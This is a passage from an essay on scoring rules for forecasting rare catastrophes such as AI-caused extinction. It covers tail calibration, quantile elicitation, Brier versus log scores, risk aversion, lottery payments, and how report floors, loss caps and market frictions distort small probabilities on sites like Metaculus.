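For an extreme example with the log score, let G be the Pareto distribution above and H a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.9, which has an infinite mean. If a forecaster gives H a weight of 0.1% and G the rest, her log score falls by at most 0.001 points on average, but her estimate of the expected loss rises from $11 billion to infinity.

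Under the theorem, the true distribution still has the best expected score, and many wrong tails worsen the expected score by more than this. But two nearly equal scores don't imply that the tails are similar. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once does not solve the problem. If a set of scoring rules rates every forecast with too heavy a tail at least a fixed amount worse than the truth, its penalties for forecasts with too light a tail have no upper limit. Such a set could be used to check whether a tail is correct, but it would be useless for ranking imperfect forecasts, which is the purpose of scoring.

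### Looking only at the extremes

Giving the tail more weight helps little in the example. A threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each term in the integral by a weight, for instance 1 above $100 billion and 0 below. With the weights, Ben does worse than Anna by one part in 30,000 instead of one in 44,000. The score remains proper, which it would not if the organiser discarded every case without a disaster, since people who always predict disaster would then look best. But Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem covers weighted scores too.

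Allen and colleagues propose a separate check, tail calibration, which tests how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and how severe those outcomes are. To test frequency, the analyst divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number the forecasts implied. The result should be close to 1. To test severity, the analyst works out, for each outcome above the threshold, what share of the forecast's tail lies between the threshold and the outcome. Those shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecast tails were too light.

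They tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. A model based on the logistic distribution had a CRPS about 1% better than one based on a distribution designed for extremes. But its tails were clearly too light, while the other model's tails were broadly reliable. Someone choosing by CRPS alone would have picked the model that was worse at predicting heavy rain.

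Weather services can run this check because heavy rain is common enough. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was near the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 400 cases in a dataset of that size. A hundred questions about catastrophes would most likely produce no cases, whether the true probability is 0.1% or 0.001%. Passing the check also doesn't prove insight, because a forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution of rainfall passes it.

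AI benchmarks produce results quickly enough to provide some evidence about the tails of forecasts. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks over the following years. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the median forecast for mid-2022 was about 13%, but the best system reached about 50%, a level forecasters had expected around 2025. By mid-2023 the best result was about 70%. Systems also did far better than expected in the first year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although progress in resisting manipulated images was slower than forecast.

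The forecasters gave too little probability to a score of 50%. The range did not cause this error, because a benchmark score cannot fall outside 0% to 100%. The case suggests that the tails of AI forecasts may be too thin, but it is weak evidence. If two of four results exceed the forecasts' 95th percentiles, that is ten times the 0.2 results the forecasts implied, but one unexpectedly good year for language models could explain both.

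### Asking for quantiles

An organiser can avoid choosing a maximum value by giving forecasters a set of probabilities and asking for the value that corresponds to each one. Statisticians call these values quantiles. A forecaster's 95% quantile, for example, is the value that she thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 participants to answer some questions by giving probabilities for five bins and others by giving the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The correlation between participants' accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth for quantiles, compared with 17% for bins.

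Part of the reason is how bin scores behaved in the researchers' simulations. When an outcome was close to what people expected, the scores covered only a narrow range. When it was far from what they expected, the only forecasters with perfect scores were poor ones who had happened to put extreme probabilities in the right place. Quantiles had a drawback too, because some participants gave values that went down as the percentages went up, which is impossible.

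The study is good evidence that quantiles help to identify skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the highest quantile was 95% and our forecaster's belief concerns the last 0.1%. The researchers also used a different score for each format, which may explain part of the quantiles' advantage.

Quantiles need their own scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) shows that a forecaster who chooses a threshold and gets a yes-or-no score for whether the outcome falls below it would pick one end of the range. A proper rule deducts points in proportion to the distance between her answer and the outcome, at different rates on the two sides. For the 99.9% quantile, she loses 0.999 points for each dollar the outcome is above her answer and 0.001 points for each dollar it is below. Raising her answer slightly improves her expected score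 as long as the outcome has more than a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, so her best answer is the amount that the outcome has exactly a 0.1% chance of exceeding.

In the Pareto example, the 99.9% quantile is $534 billion. Reporting $100 billion instead raises the expected penalty by 9%, a far stronger incentive than the one part in 44,000 that Ben lost under the CRPS. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high quantiles as a partial solution, because their theorem concerns the limiting shape of the tail and a quantile is a specific point on it. But about nine-tenths of the expected penalty comes from the one outcome in a thousand that exceeds the answer, so although the incentive exists in advance, evidence about who was right may take centuries to arrive. Kiefer's proof also covers rules that use the logarithm of the loss, which would keep a single enormous outcome from outweighing all the others.

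*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes this kind of question for catastrophes. Forecasters would be given probabilities such as 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1%, and would choose a cut-off for each. Our forecaster, asked which death toll from AI has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded before the deadline, would answer a tenth of humanity. No floor or top restricts her answer and no bins influence it, but she still has to judge a tiny probability.

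A limit can return when the organiser combines the answers. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts, each expert typically gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The method gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated on test questions with known answers and who are informative, meaning that they concentrate their probability in a small part of the possible range. The analyst needs a range with two ends to measure informativeness, so she constructs an "intrinsic range". She takes the lowest and highest of the experts' values (and the true answer, for test questions) and usually extends the range at each end by 10% of the distance between them.

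If every expert believed the Pareto distribution above, they would all give a 5% quantile of $1.05 billion and a 95% quantile of $15.2 billion. The intrinsic range would end at $16.7 billion, or at about $20 billion on a logarithmic axis. The method would put the top 5% of the probability between $15.2 billion and the end of the range, although the experts give a 4.5% chance to losses above $16.7 billion. One expert with a much higher answer would extend the range for everyone and make all the others look more informative, even though their answers had not changed. Asking for a 99.9% quantile as well would move the end of the range to about $590 billion.

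### Taleb, Tetlock and yes-or-no questions

The largest dispute about fat-tailed harms, those dominated by rare, enormous cases, is whether yes-or-no forecasts are useful for them. In 2022, Nassim Taleb, known for his books on extreme events, and his co-authors attacked research on superforecasters. According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, Taleb's group called the research a "masquerade" that tried to estimate tails with "sports-like" tournaments instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. They doubted that better forecasts of ordinary events matter if forecasters miss the rare event that causes the damage.

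The Pareto example supports this objection. Two people who put the chance of a loss above $1 trillion at 0.05% and 0.07% get almost the same score on a yes-or-no question, even though one may expect twice as much damage as the other. A correct "yes" also earns the same score whether the loss is $1.1 trillion or $50 trillion.

Tetlock and colleagues answered that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to estimate tails. Its questions concerned events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening soon. On more than 400 questions, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. They agreed that estimating the tail of, say, a war between the US and China would require forecasts of whole distributions and different scores. They also accepted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get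 rarer, and said that nobody had tested how far the methods would extend to rarer events.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody can do without probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors concede that some claims of risk are frivolous, and want to limit precaution to systemic risks with fat tails. But Tetlock and colleagues argue that deciding which alarming stories qualify, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, takes at least a tacit judgment of how likely each one is. The same disagreement had helped end Taleb and Tetlock's attempt to write a paper together in 2013. Tetlock thought that protecting institutions against every extreme event would be too expensive, so somebody would have to set priorities, and therefore estimate probabilities.

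Both sides are right about different quantities. A single yes-or-no forecast gives very little information about expected damage, but choosing between precautions requires some estimate of how likely the damage is. A series of yes-or-no questions can supply part of the information about damage that Taleb finds missing. Forecasters can give the chance of a loss above $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and so on, and the analyst can draw a curve through their answers. The area under the curve is the expected loss up to the last threshold.

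This works only if forecasters can enter very small numbers. In the Pareto example, the chances of exceeding $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion are all below 0.1%. With a report floor of 0.1%, forecasters would have to enter 0.1% for all three, and the range from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would add $99 billion to the expected loss instead of less than $2 billion. An organiser who has to keep such a floor should stop the series at $100 billion and ask for the 99.9% quantile instead.

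## Choosing a scoring rule: what accuracy near zero is worth

Even when a form accepts 0.1%, our forecaster needs a reason to enter it. If she believes 0.1%, that is her best report under both the Brier score and the log score. But if entering 1% would lose her only a fraction of a cent, she may not bother to work out whether she believes 0.1% or 1%.

The difference between a probability of 0.1% and one of 1% is larger than it looks. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% to about 1%. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 1% is therefore claiming as much extra evidence as a positive test would provide.

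### The price of a tenfold error

The expected cost of a false report is the difference between the expected score for honesty and the expected score for that report. For the Brier score it is (p − q)², which in this case is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

For the log score it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), or

0.001 × ln(0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067.

We can compare the two losses only if the log score also has a worst value. If reports are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as on Metaculus, the log score runs from −6.908 to −0.001, and the loss of 0.0067 is about 0.001 of that range. Suppose an organiser pays $100 for the best possible score, nothing for the worst, and a proportional amount in between. Reporting 1% then costs our forecaster 0.8 cents under the Brier score and 10 cents under the log score.

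Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting a belief depends only on the gap in percentage points, so reporting 1% when you believe 0.1% is penalized exactly as much as reporting 30.9% when you believe 30%. The log score penalizes the first error 35 times as much as the second. But its penalty also shrinks at lower probabilities. If you report ten times your actual belief, the log penalty falls to about a tenth, and the Brier penalty to a hundredth, when that belief is one-tenth as large.

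The penalty for understating a small risk is even smaller. If our forecaster reports 0.01%, the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.00000081, a hundredth of the penalty for being ten times too high. Under the log score it is 0.0014, about a fifth of the corresponding penalty.

### A ceiling for every bounded rule

Another formula can improve on these amounts, but only up to a limit. Take any proper rule that gives scores between 0 and 1, a forecaster with belief q, and a false report p that is higher than q but below 50%. Let A be the honest report's score minus the false report's score if the event happens, and let B be the same difference if it does not.

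Because the rule is proper, somebody who really believes p must not gain by reporting q:

pA + (1 − p)B ≤ 0.

So B is at most −A × p/(1 − p). The forecaster who believes q gains qA + (1 − q)B from honesty, and substituting the limit on B shows that this is at most −A × (p − q)/(1 − p). Since both payments lie between 0 and 1, −A cannot exceed 1. Her gain is therefore at most

(p − q) / (1 − p).

For small probabilities, this is roughly the gap between belief and report. The same argument applies to false reports below q, using the absolute value of the gap.

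If a forecaster believes a risk is 0.1% and $100 is at stake, no proper scoring rule can pay her, on average, more than 91 cents extra for reporting 0.1% instead of 1%, or more than 10 cents extra for reporting 0.1% instead of 0%. To raise that 10 cents to $100, an organiser would need a stake of at least $100,000, or $100 million with the Brier score.

A bounded rule can thus be strictly proper and still give forecasters almost no reason to think hard about the tail. Theorems about propriety establish which report has the best expected score, but not whether the improvement in score is worth the effort of finding that report.

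### Betting against the prior

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the bounded rule that best rewards research. In their model, the organiser and the forecaster start with the same probability, the prior. The forecaster can either do research, which moves her belief up or down, or skip it and report the prior. The best rule maximises how much more she can expect to be paid if she does the research.

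The bounded rule that most rewards a change of belief offers two bets, one for reports above the prior and one for reports below it. Suppose the prior is 0.1% and the budget is $100. Anyone who reports more than 0.1% receives $100 if the catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone who reports less receives 10 cents if it does not happen and nothing if it does. At a belief of exactly 0.1%, both bets are worth 10 cents. If research raises the forecaster's belief to 1%, the first bet is worth $1.00 and the second 9.9 cents, so she gains about 90 cents by choosing the first. That is 0.9% of the budget, the most a bounded rule can offer for this change of belief.

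She can't count on that gain when she decides whether to start, because the research may lower her belief instead. Suppose it either raises her belief to 1% or rules the catastrophe out. The two possible beliefs must average 0.1%, so the first result has a 10% chance. The expected reward for doing the research is then a tenth of 90 cents, or 9 cents. The table compares this with the expected reward under the two standard scores.

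| Rule | Expected reward for the research, per $100 at stake | Stake needed to cover research costing $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 cents | $111 million |
| Log score, reports between 0.1% and 99.9% | 2 cents | $4.9 million |
| Two-way bet at 0.1% | 9 cents | $1.1 million |

The two-way bet rewards this research a hundred times as much as the Brier score does, and its organiser is very unlikely to have to pay the full $1.1 million. But the large payment is due only after a catastrophe, when money may be worth little.

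The bet also reveals only which side of the prior a forecaster is on, because a forecaster who concludes 0.2% and one who concludes 50% make the same choice and get the same payments. Our forecaster, who believes exactly 0.1%, could report 1% at no cost. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the only best one. But if that share is 1% of the budget and the rule is the Brier score, the extra reward for precision is a hundredth of an already tiny amount.

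The organiser also has to know the prior, but estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude. Rules that ignore the prior can do much worse. Li and colleagues proved that the gain from the Brier score can be as low as the square of the gain from the best rule, so a gain of 1% of the budget becomes 0.01%. They also proved that no other such rule can guarantee more than 32 times the gain that the Brier score guarantees.

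### How much research a forecaster buys

Research is rarely all or nothing. In the model of Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, an expert learns about the probability of an event by flipping a coin with that probability of heads. Each flip costs her c, and she stops when another flip would improve her expected score by less than that. When flips are cheap, she buys approximately

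n = √( p(1 − p) R″(p) / 2c )

flips, where p is the true probability and R″(p) measures how sharply the expected score for an honest report curves at p. For the Brier score, R″ is the same everywhere, so research falls off towards zero along with p(1 − p). For the log score, R″ is 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels that term, and the expert does the same amount of research at every probability.

Suppose flips are priced so that an expert would buy a million of them for an event with a 50% chance. Under the Brier score, she would buy only about 63,000 for an event with a 0.1% chance, see about 63 heads, and typically be off by 13% of the true value. Under the log score, she would still buy a million for that event, see about 1,000 heads, and typically be off by about 3%.

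This is an advantage of the log score, but the same effort still gives worse relative precision for rare events. The same million flips would typically put her within 0.1% of the true value if the probability were one half. AI risk is also harder to estimate than a coin's bias, because nobody can sample AI catastrophes.

### Risk aversion

Raising the stakes to strengthen weak incentives also makes the payment riskier. The standard argument that forecasters will report honestly assumes they care only about the average payment, not its risk.

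Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay follows the Brier score, with a maximum of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 whatever happens. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75.

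Near zero, a moderate dislike of risk can multiply the report. Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, in which a payment of z has the value −e^(−θz) and a larger θ means more risk aversion. Measuring z as a share of the stake and applying their assumption to the Brier score, the best report p solves

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(θ(1 − 2p)).

Suppose someone would swap an even chance of winning $100 for a certain $41.50, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.69. With $100 at stake, her best report is 0.2% if she believes the probability is 0.1%, twice her belief, and 35% if she believes it is 30%. A more cautious person, who values the same even chance at only $25, would report about 1.1% if she believed the probability was 0.1%.

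In this model, θ rises in proportion to the stake. If the organiser raises the stake from $100 to $1,000, the first person's best report climbs from 0.2% to about 14%. Exponential utility probably exaggerates the jump, since people with savings are less troubled by a larger prize. Even so, an organiser can't simply multiply the budget until thinking about the tail is worth forecasters' time, because a larger stake also distorts their reports more.

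If she knows θ, she can correct the payments. She takes any proper score S between 0 and 1 and pays

−(1/θ) × ln(1 − S(1 − e^(−θ))),

which is the certain amount that the forecaster values as much as a lottery ticket with probability S of winning the full stake. Liu and Saona show that the best rule for rewarding research is then still a two-way bet at the prior, with amounts that depend only on the prior and θ. A little risk aversion can even help. In an example with a prior of 50% and research that moves it to 25% or 75%, a risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 0.25 of the stake for the research, and one with a θ of 0.69 would pay up to 0.263. As θ grows very large, the amount falls to zero.

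But organisers seldom know θ, which differs between forecasters. Liu and Saona proved that a rule with fixed payments that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can reveal at most whether a belief is above or below 50% (apart from beliefs of exactly 0% or 100%). Nearly everyone's belief about an AI catastrophe would fall on the same side of 50%, so such a rule would barely distinguish between forecasters.

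### Paying in lottery tickets

The organiser can use each forecaster's score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize. If she wants the best chance of winning, she does best to report her true belief, whatever her attitude to risk. The organiser therefore doesn't need to work out what a lottery ticket is worth to her. Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed this method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, and many experimental economists adopted it.

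Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether a quadratic scoring rule leads people to report honestly. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red and a blue urn and were told the chance that the computer had selected the red one, such as 8 in 10. They were then asked to report that chance, so the researchers knew the honest answer. A student who reported p had a 1 − (1 − p)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − p² chance if it was blue. Each student did this for ten rounds, with chances between 20% and 80%.

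Each group had about 60 students. All the students read that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments.

| Information about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| A verbal description of how the draw works | 24.5% |
| The chances of winning for each report, and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
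| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |

Only 15% of the students given full numbers were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those given none. For chances other than 50%, students reported falsely 52.8% of the time with the numbers and 20.3% without. Most of the extra false reports were shifted towards 50%. Another group started with no numbers but saw after each round the chance of winning that their answers had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

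The students' risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues point to hedging and to people's difficulty combining two chances into one. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports it has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, her chances become 91% and 51%. Her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, and the improvement if the urn is blue is easy to see. When the researchers asked 162 people to pick a pair of lotteries, without mentioning beliefs, most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

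Nobody in this experiment faced a chance below 20%, but the temptation to hedge should be stronger near zero. If our forecaster overstates the risk a hundredfold, reporting 10% instead of 0.1%, her chance of the prize after a catastrophe rises from 0.2% to 19%, while her chance without one falls by about one percentage point, from almost 100% to 99%.

Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an adding contest. When participants were not given numbers about the payments, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than equally good women did. The gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant when participants were given the numbers.

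*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. New experiments by Healy and Kagel weaken the case against lottery payments. Their participants seldom misreported on easy questions, even with full information, and when they tried to repeat the Pittsburgh result, they found that it was sensitive to the screen design. Most people also told the truth under a rule that did not reward it. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison of methods by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which found that theoretically sound payments did not always produce better data online than simply asking people for their beliefs.

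These experiments suggest that many people answer honestly by default and that detailed payment tables can distract them. An organiser should tell forecasters, truthfully, that honest reports earn the best expected score, and should make the formula available without showing the payoff for every possible answer beside the answer box. Professional forecasters who study the rules closely may respond differently from students, but none of these experiments tested professionals at a probability of 0.1%.

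Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a belief exceeds some threshold, with larger differences in reward between the answers. Two-way bets can do this for small probabilities. Suppose an organiser divides $100 equally among three bets with thresholds of 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. Our forecaster's choices would place her belief between 0.03% and 0.3%. To pass for someone who believes 1%, she would have to take the wrong side of the middle bet, at an expected cost of 6.7 cents. That is eight times the cost under the Brier score, and each bet gives her only two options, so she cannot choose a middle one. However, the organiser cannot tell a belief of 0.05% from one of 0.2%.

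### The case for log scoring

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended log scores for existential risk, arguing that they are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The calculations above support this. Even with reports limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, our forecaster's penalty for reporting 1%, as a share of each score's range, is twelve times as large under the log score as under the Brier score.

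They also argued that false certainty about a risk to human survival should be unforgivable, as it is under the log score. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets the worst possible Brier score on that question, but she can recover. If she does 0.01 points better than a rival on every other question, she makes up a full point in 100 questions. Under the log score, the same error makes her total minus infinity, and no later forecast can change that.

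Some scholars would go further and penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates do more harm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rejected this because a skewed rule would reward forecasters for reporting numbers they don't believe. They also thought it would damage the field's credibility. They would rather educate policymakers who ignore any risk below 1% than inflate the forecasts. Decision-makers can account for the greater harm of a missed catastrophe later, when they choose how to respond to an honest forecast of, say, 0.1%.

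That is the right place for it, since a reader who sees a 1% forecast made under a skewed rule can't tell how much of it is belief and how much is caution. But the log score also treats errors of equal proportion unequally. In expectation, our forecaster loses about five times as much by reporting a probability ten times too high as by reporting one ten times too low. The infinite penalty applies only to a report of exactly zero, so someone who reports one in a billion avoids it.

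A more practical objection is that nobody can pay an infinite loss. Most forecasters would not agree to pay anything, and Liu and Saona, like much of the literature, assume that payments can't fall below zero. A score without money attached can be minus infinity, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hoped to motivate people partly through recognition, with titles such as "superforecaster". But there is also a limit to how far a reputation can fall. A score of minus infinity also hides the rest of a forecaster's record, so a single mistyped zero can rank her below someone who guessed at random on every question.

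Any log score that pays money therefore needs a limit on either the reports or the losses. With the limits on reports used above, an error that would otherwise bring an infinite loss loses only the $100 stake, and the expected penalty for reporting a 0.1% risk as 1% is 10 cents. That is still a better incentive than the Brier score offers, so the log score is the better of the two for questions about catastrophes.

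## Limiting reports or limiting losses

Suppose an organiser wants to use the log score but must limit each forecaster's loss to 4.61 points, the loss for reporting 1% on an event that happens. She can set a report floor, which rejects any probability below 1%, or a loss cap, which allows any probability but counts every score worse than −4.61 as −4.61. The worst possible score is the same under both methods, but the floor pushes reports of small probabilities up, while the cap pushes them down.

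| Belief | Best report with a 1% floor | Best report with a loss cap of −4.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Setting a floor on reports is simpler than limiting losses. If a forecaster's belief is below the floor, every number she may enter is too high, so she gets her best expected score by entering the floor itself. Forecasters whose beliefs lie inside the limits still do best by reporting them honestly. If the floor is 1%, a reader who knows this can therefore interpret a report of exactly 1% as "1% or less".

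### Why a capped loss favours zero

Let c be the probability at which the cap takes effect, here 1%. Every report below c earns the same score, ln c, if the event happens, and a lower report earns slightly more if it doesn't. Zero is therefore the best report below c, and its expected score is q ln c.

A forecaster whose belief is below c does better with zero than with honesty, because her honest report is one of those that zero beats. If her belief is above c, she has to compare q ln c with the expected score for honesty, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Zero wins if

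q ln(q/c) < −(1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The left side is the extra loss from reporting zero if the event happens, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is what zero saves if nothing happens, multiplied by the chance of that. For small probabilities the right side is approximately q, so the condition becomes ln(q/c) < 1, or

q < e × c,

where e is about 2.718. With c at 1%, this gives 2.72%, and solving the exact inequality gives 2.68%. Nobody who understands the rule would report anything between zero and 2.68%. A published 0% could come from someone who believes 2.5% or from someone who believes one in a billion.

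A looser cap lowers the threshold but does not remove it. If c is 0.1%, zero is the best report for every belief below 0.27%, which still includes our forecaster's. For an honest report to be her best choice, the organiser would have to set c below about 0.037% and so allow losses of up to 7.91 points. That is one point more than she would lose in a catastrophe after reporting honestly, and the same margin is needed for any small belief.

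Adding a report floor below c does not solve the problem. If the form accepts nothing below 0.1% and the loss cap stays at −4.61, our forecaster reports 0.1% and looks honest, but someone who believes 2% also reports 0.1%. The cap stops affecting reports only when the floor is at least c.

One defence of loss caps is that forecasters gain little by lying, but even a small gain can change what they report. *LLM eBay* (2026), a proposal for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, includes a capped score and a proof that truthful reports remain approximately optimal, meaning that lying can improve a score only slightly. In the example with a 1% cap, a forecaster can gain at most 0.01 points by reporting zero, and our forecaster gains only 0.001. Her report can still change from 0.1% to zero, because the rewards for accuracy near zero are also only thousandths of a point. The marketplace's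 defence also depends on truthful sellers almost never reaching the cap, but on a question about a catastrophe, the cap applies whenever the catastrophe happens.

### Where the limit enters the formula

An organiser can let forecasters enter any probability and still avoid an infinite loss without rewarding reports of zero. She scores any report below 1% as if it were 1%, whichever way the question resolves, so reports of 0%, 0.1% and 1% earn the same score. Our forecaster gains nothing by lying, and the organiser can publish the 0.1% that the forecaster entered. The rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper below 1%, so it relies on people to be honest when another answer would score just as well.

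A slightly different formula caps the loss instead. The program takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and raises it to 1% if it is lower. After a catastrophe, the result is the same as before. If there is no catastrophe, a report of zero loses nothing, because it gave a probability of 100% to what happened, while a report of 1% loses 0.01 points.

Programmers can easily make this change without noticing its effect. In *AlphaBet*, which presents a method for training language models to forecast, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a floor of 0.001 under the probability inside the logarithm and note that the log score is then no longer exactly proper. By the formula above, a model trained with this score on yes-or-no questions would score best on average by reporting zero whenever its belief was below 0.27%.

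### Mixing in a constant

Another way to avoid infinite losses is to blend every forecast with a little ignorance. Suppose the organiser scores a mixture of 99% of the forecaster's report and 1% of a coin flip:

s = 0.99p + 0.005.

Even a report of zero counts as 0.5%, so the worst log score is −5.30. The rule is proper for the blended number s, so a forecaster who knows about the blending will try to make s equal her belief. If she believes the risk is 1%, she should report 0.51%. If she believes it is 0.1%, she cannot get s that low, and her best report is zero.

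The published figure then depends on whether the organiser chooses the raw reports or the blended figures. If forecasters adjust their reports to undo the blending, the raw reports are too low, while the blended figures are correct for beliefs between 0.5% and 99.5% and are 0.5% for any smaller belief. If forecasters don't adjust, the raw reports match their beliefs, but a belief of 0.1% produces a blended figure of 0.6%.

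Our forecaster gains only 0.0008 points by undoing the blending, so most people would probably not bother. Someone who studies the rules of a large tournament might, as might a language model that learns from its scores on thousands of questions. The organiser can prevent this by showing forecasters the blended number before they submit and treating it as their report, so that the constant works as an ordinary floor. Metaculus comes close to this on questions about quantities, because people who submit forecasts through its API have to include the small uniform component in the curve themselves.

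### Metaculus' floor and its extinction questions

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' Baseline score is a rescaled log score on which a forecast of 50% scores zero. A forecaster who reports the site's minimum of 0.1% gains 99.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 897 if it does. A report of 1% would gain 98.6 or lose 564. Metaculus describes the same trade-off at the other end of the scale, where moving from 99% to 99.9% brings a tiny gain or a heavy loss, and advises people to use extreme probabilities only when they are sure these are appropriate. That advice is sensible for most questions, but a forecaster choosing between 0.1% and 1% should prefer 0.1% if she believes the probability is below 0.39%, and a general warning about extremes could lead her to choose 1%.

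The floor is visible in the answers to *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017. In January 2025, the median forecast among 1,285 people was 1%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%. So at least about a quarter of the forecasts were at the floor or right next to it. Some of these people may have believed the probability was 0.1%, and others that it was one in a million.

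Some forecasters may also have been gaming the question, since the points are a survival-contingent payoff. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment from the site that recommends the lowest possible probability, because nobody will care about the scores if humanity is extinct.

The XPT had no such floor, so its forecasts give an idea of what Metaculus' floor could hide. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts into annual risks. With zeros excluded, the 5th percentile for AI extinction was 1.21 in 100 million per year, or about one in a million by 2100. Metaculus' floor would have raised that forecast a thousandfold. For extinction from nuclear war, 8% of the forecasts were no higher than about 1 in 100 billion by 2100.

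The floor has less effect on the middle of the distribution. In October 2025, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a question from will_aldred (2024), had a median of 2% from 142 forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The same page listed a median of 2% from 76 forecasters on whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100, which is close to the XPT's definition of AI extinction. Both medians are twenty times the floor. A year earlier, when 70 people had answered the AGI question, Metaculus reported a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. The floor cannot explain that difference, because raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the mean.

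Comparisons over time need more care. NunoSempere's *Fixed typos* (2021), an update to a collection of forecasts, records a median of 1% and a mean of 7% (8% in an earlier version) for the extinction question in July 2019. *Is it so much to ask* later found the question at 0.3%. Before treating these numbers as a trend, readers should check which answers the site accepted at each date. On a form that stops at 1%, a median of 1% can include people who would have answered lower on a form that accepts 0.1%.

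### Price steps, fees and interest

Metaculus' *FAQ* distinguishes the site from a prediction market, where people buy shares if they think the probability implied by the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. A market has no answer box, but its price steps can still limit how low a probability it can show. Suppose a share pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens before the deadline and nothing otherwise. If prices move in steps of one cent, the lowest price is one cent, and the market cannot show a probability between 0% and 1%. Steps of a tenth of a cent would lower this limit to 0.1%.

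Fees raise the floor further. Our forecaster expects a share to cost her 0.1 cents, so she gains 0.9 cents on average by selling one for a cent. If the market charges her half a cent per share, her gain falls to 0.4 cents, and she will not sell for less than 0.6 cents. Even if all traders agreed with her, they would have no reason to push the price down to 0.1 cents.

Interest can matter much more than either. To sell a share at one cent, she has to set aside the other 99 cents in case she has to pay out. Suppose the deadline is four years away, the market pays no interest on her deposit, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Selling is worthwhile only if the price is above 14.6 cents. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 10 cents, a hundred times the probability she believes is right, and she would have no financial reason to correct it. With a deadline one year away, the minimum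 price is 3.9 cents.

Price steps, fees and forgone interest tend to keep the prices of unlikely events too high, as a report floor does. Readers can look up a report floor, but the lowest price at which anyone will bet against a catastrophe depends on the deadline, the fees and what traders could earn elsewhere. Paying interest on deposits removes most of the problem.

### Why forecasting bots limit themselves

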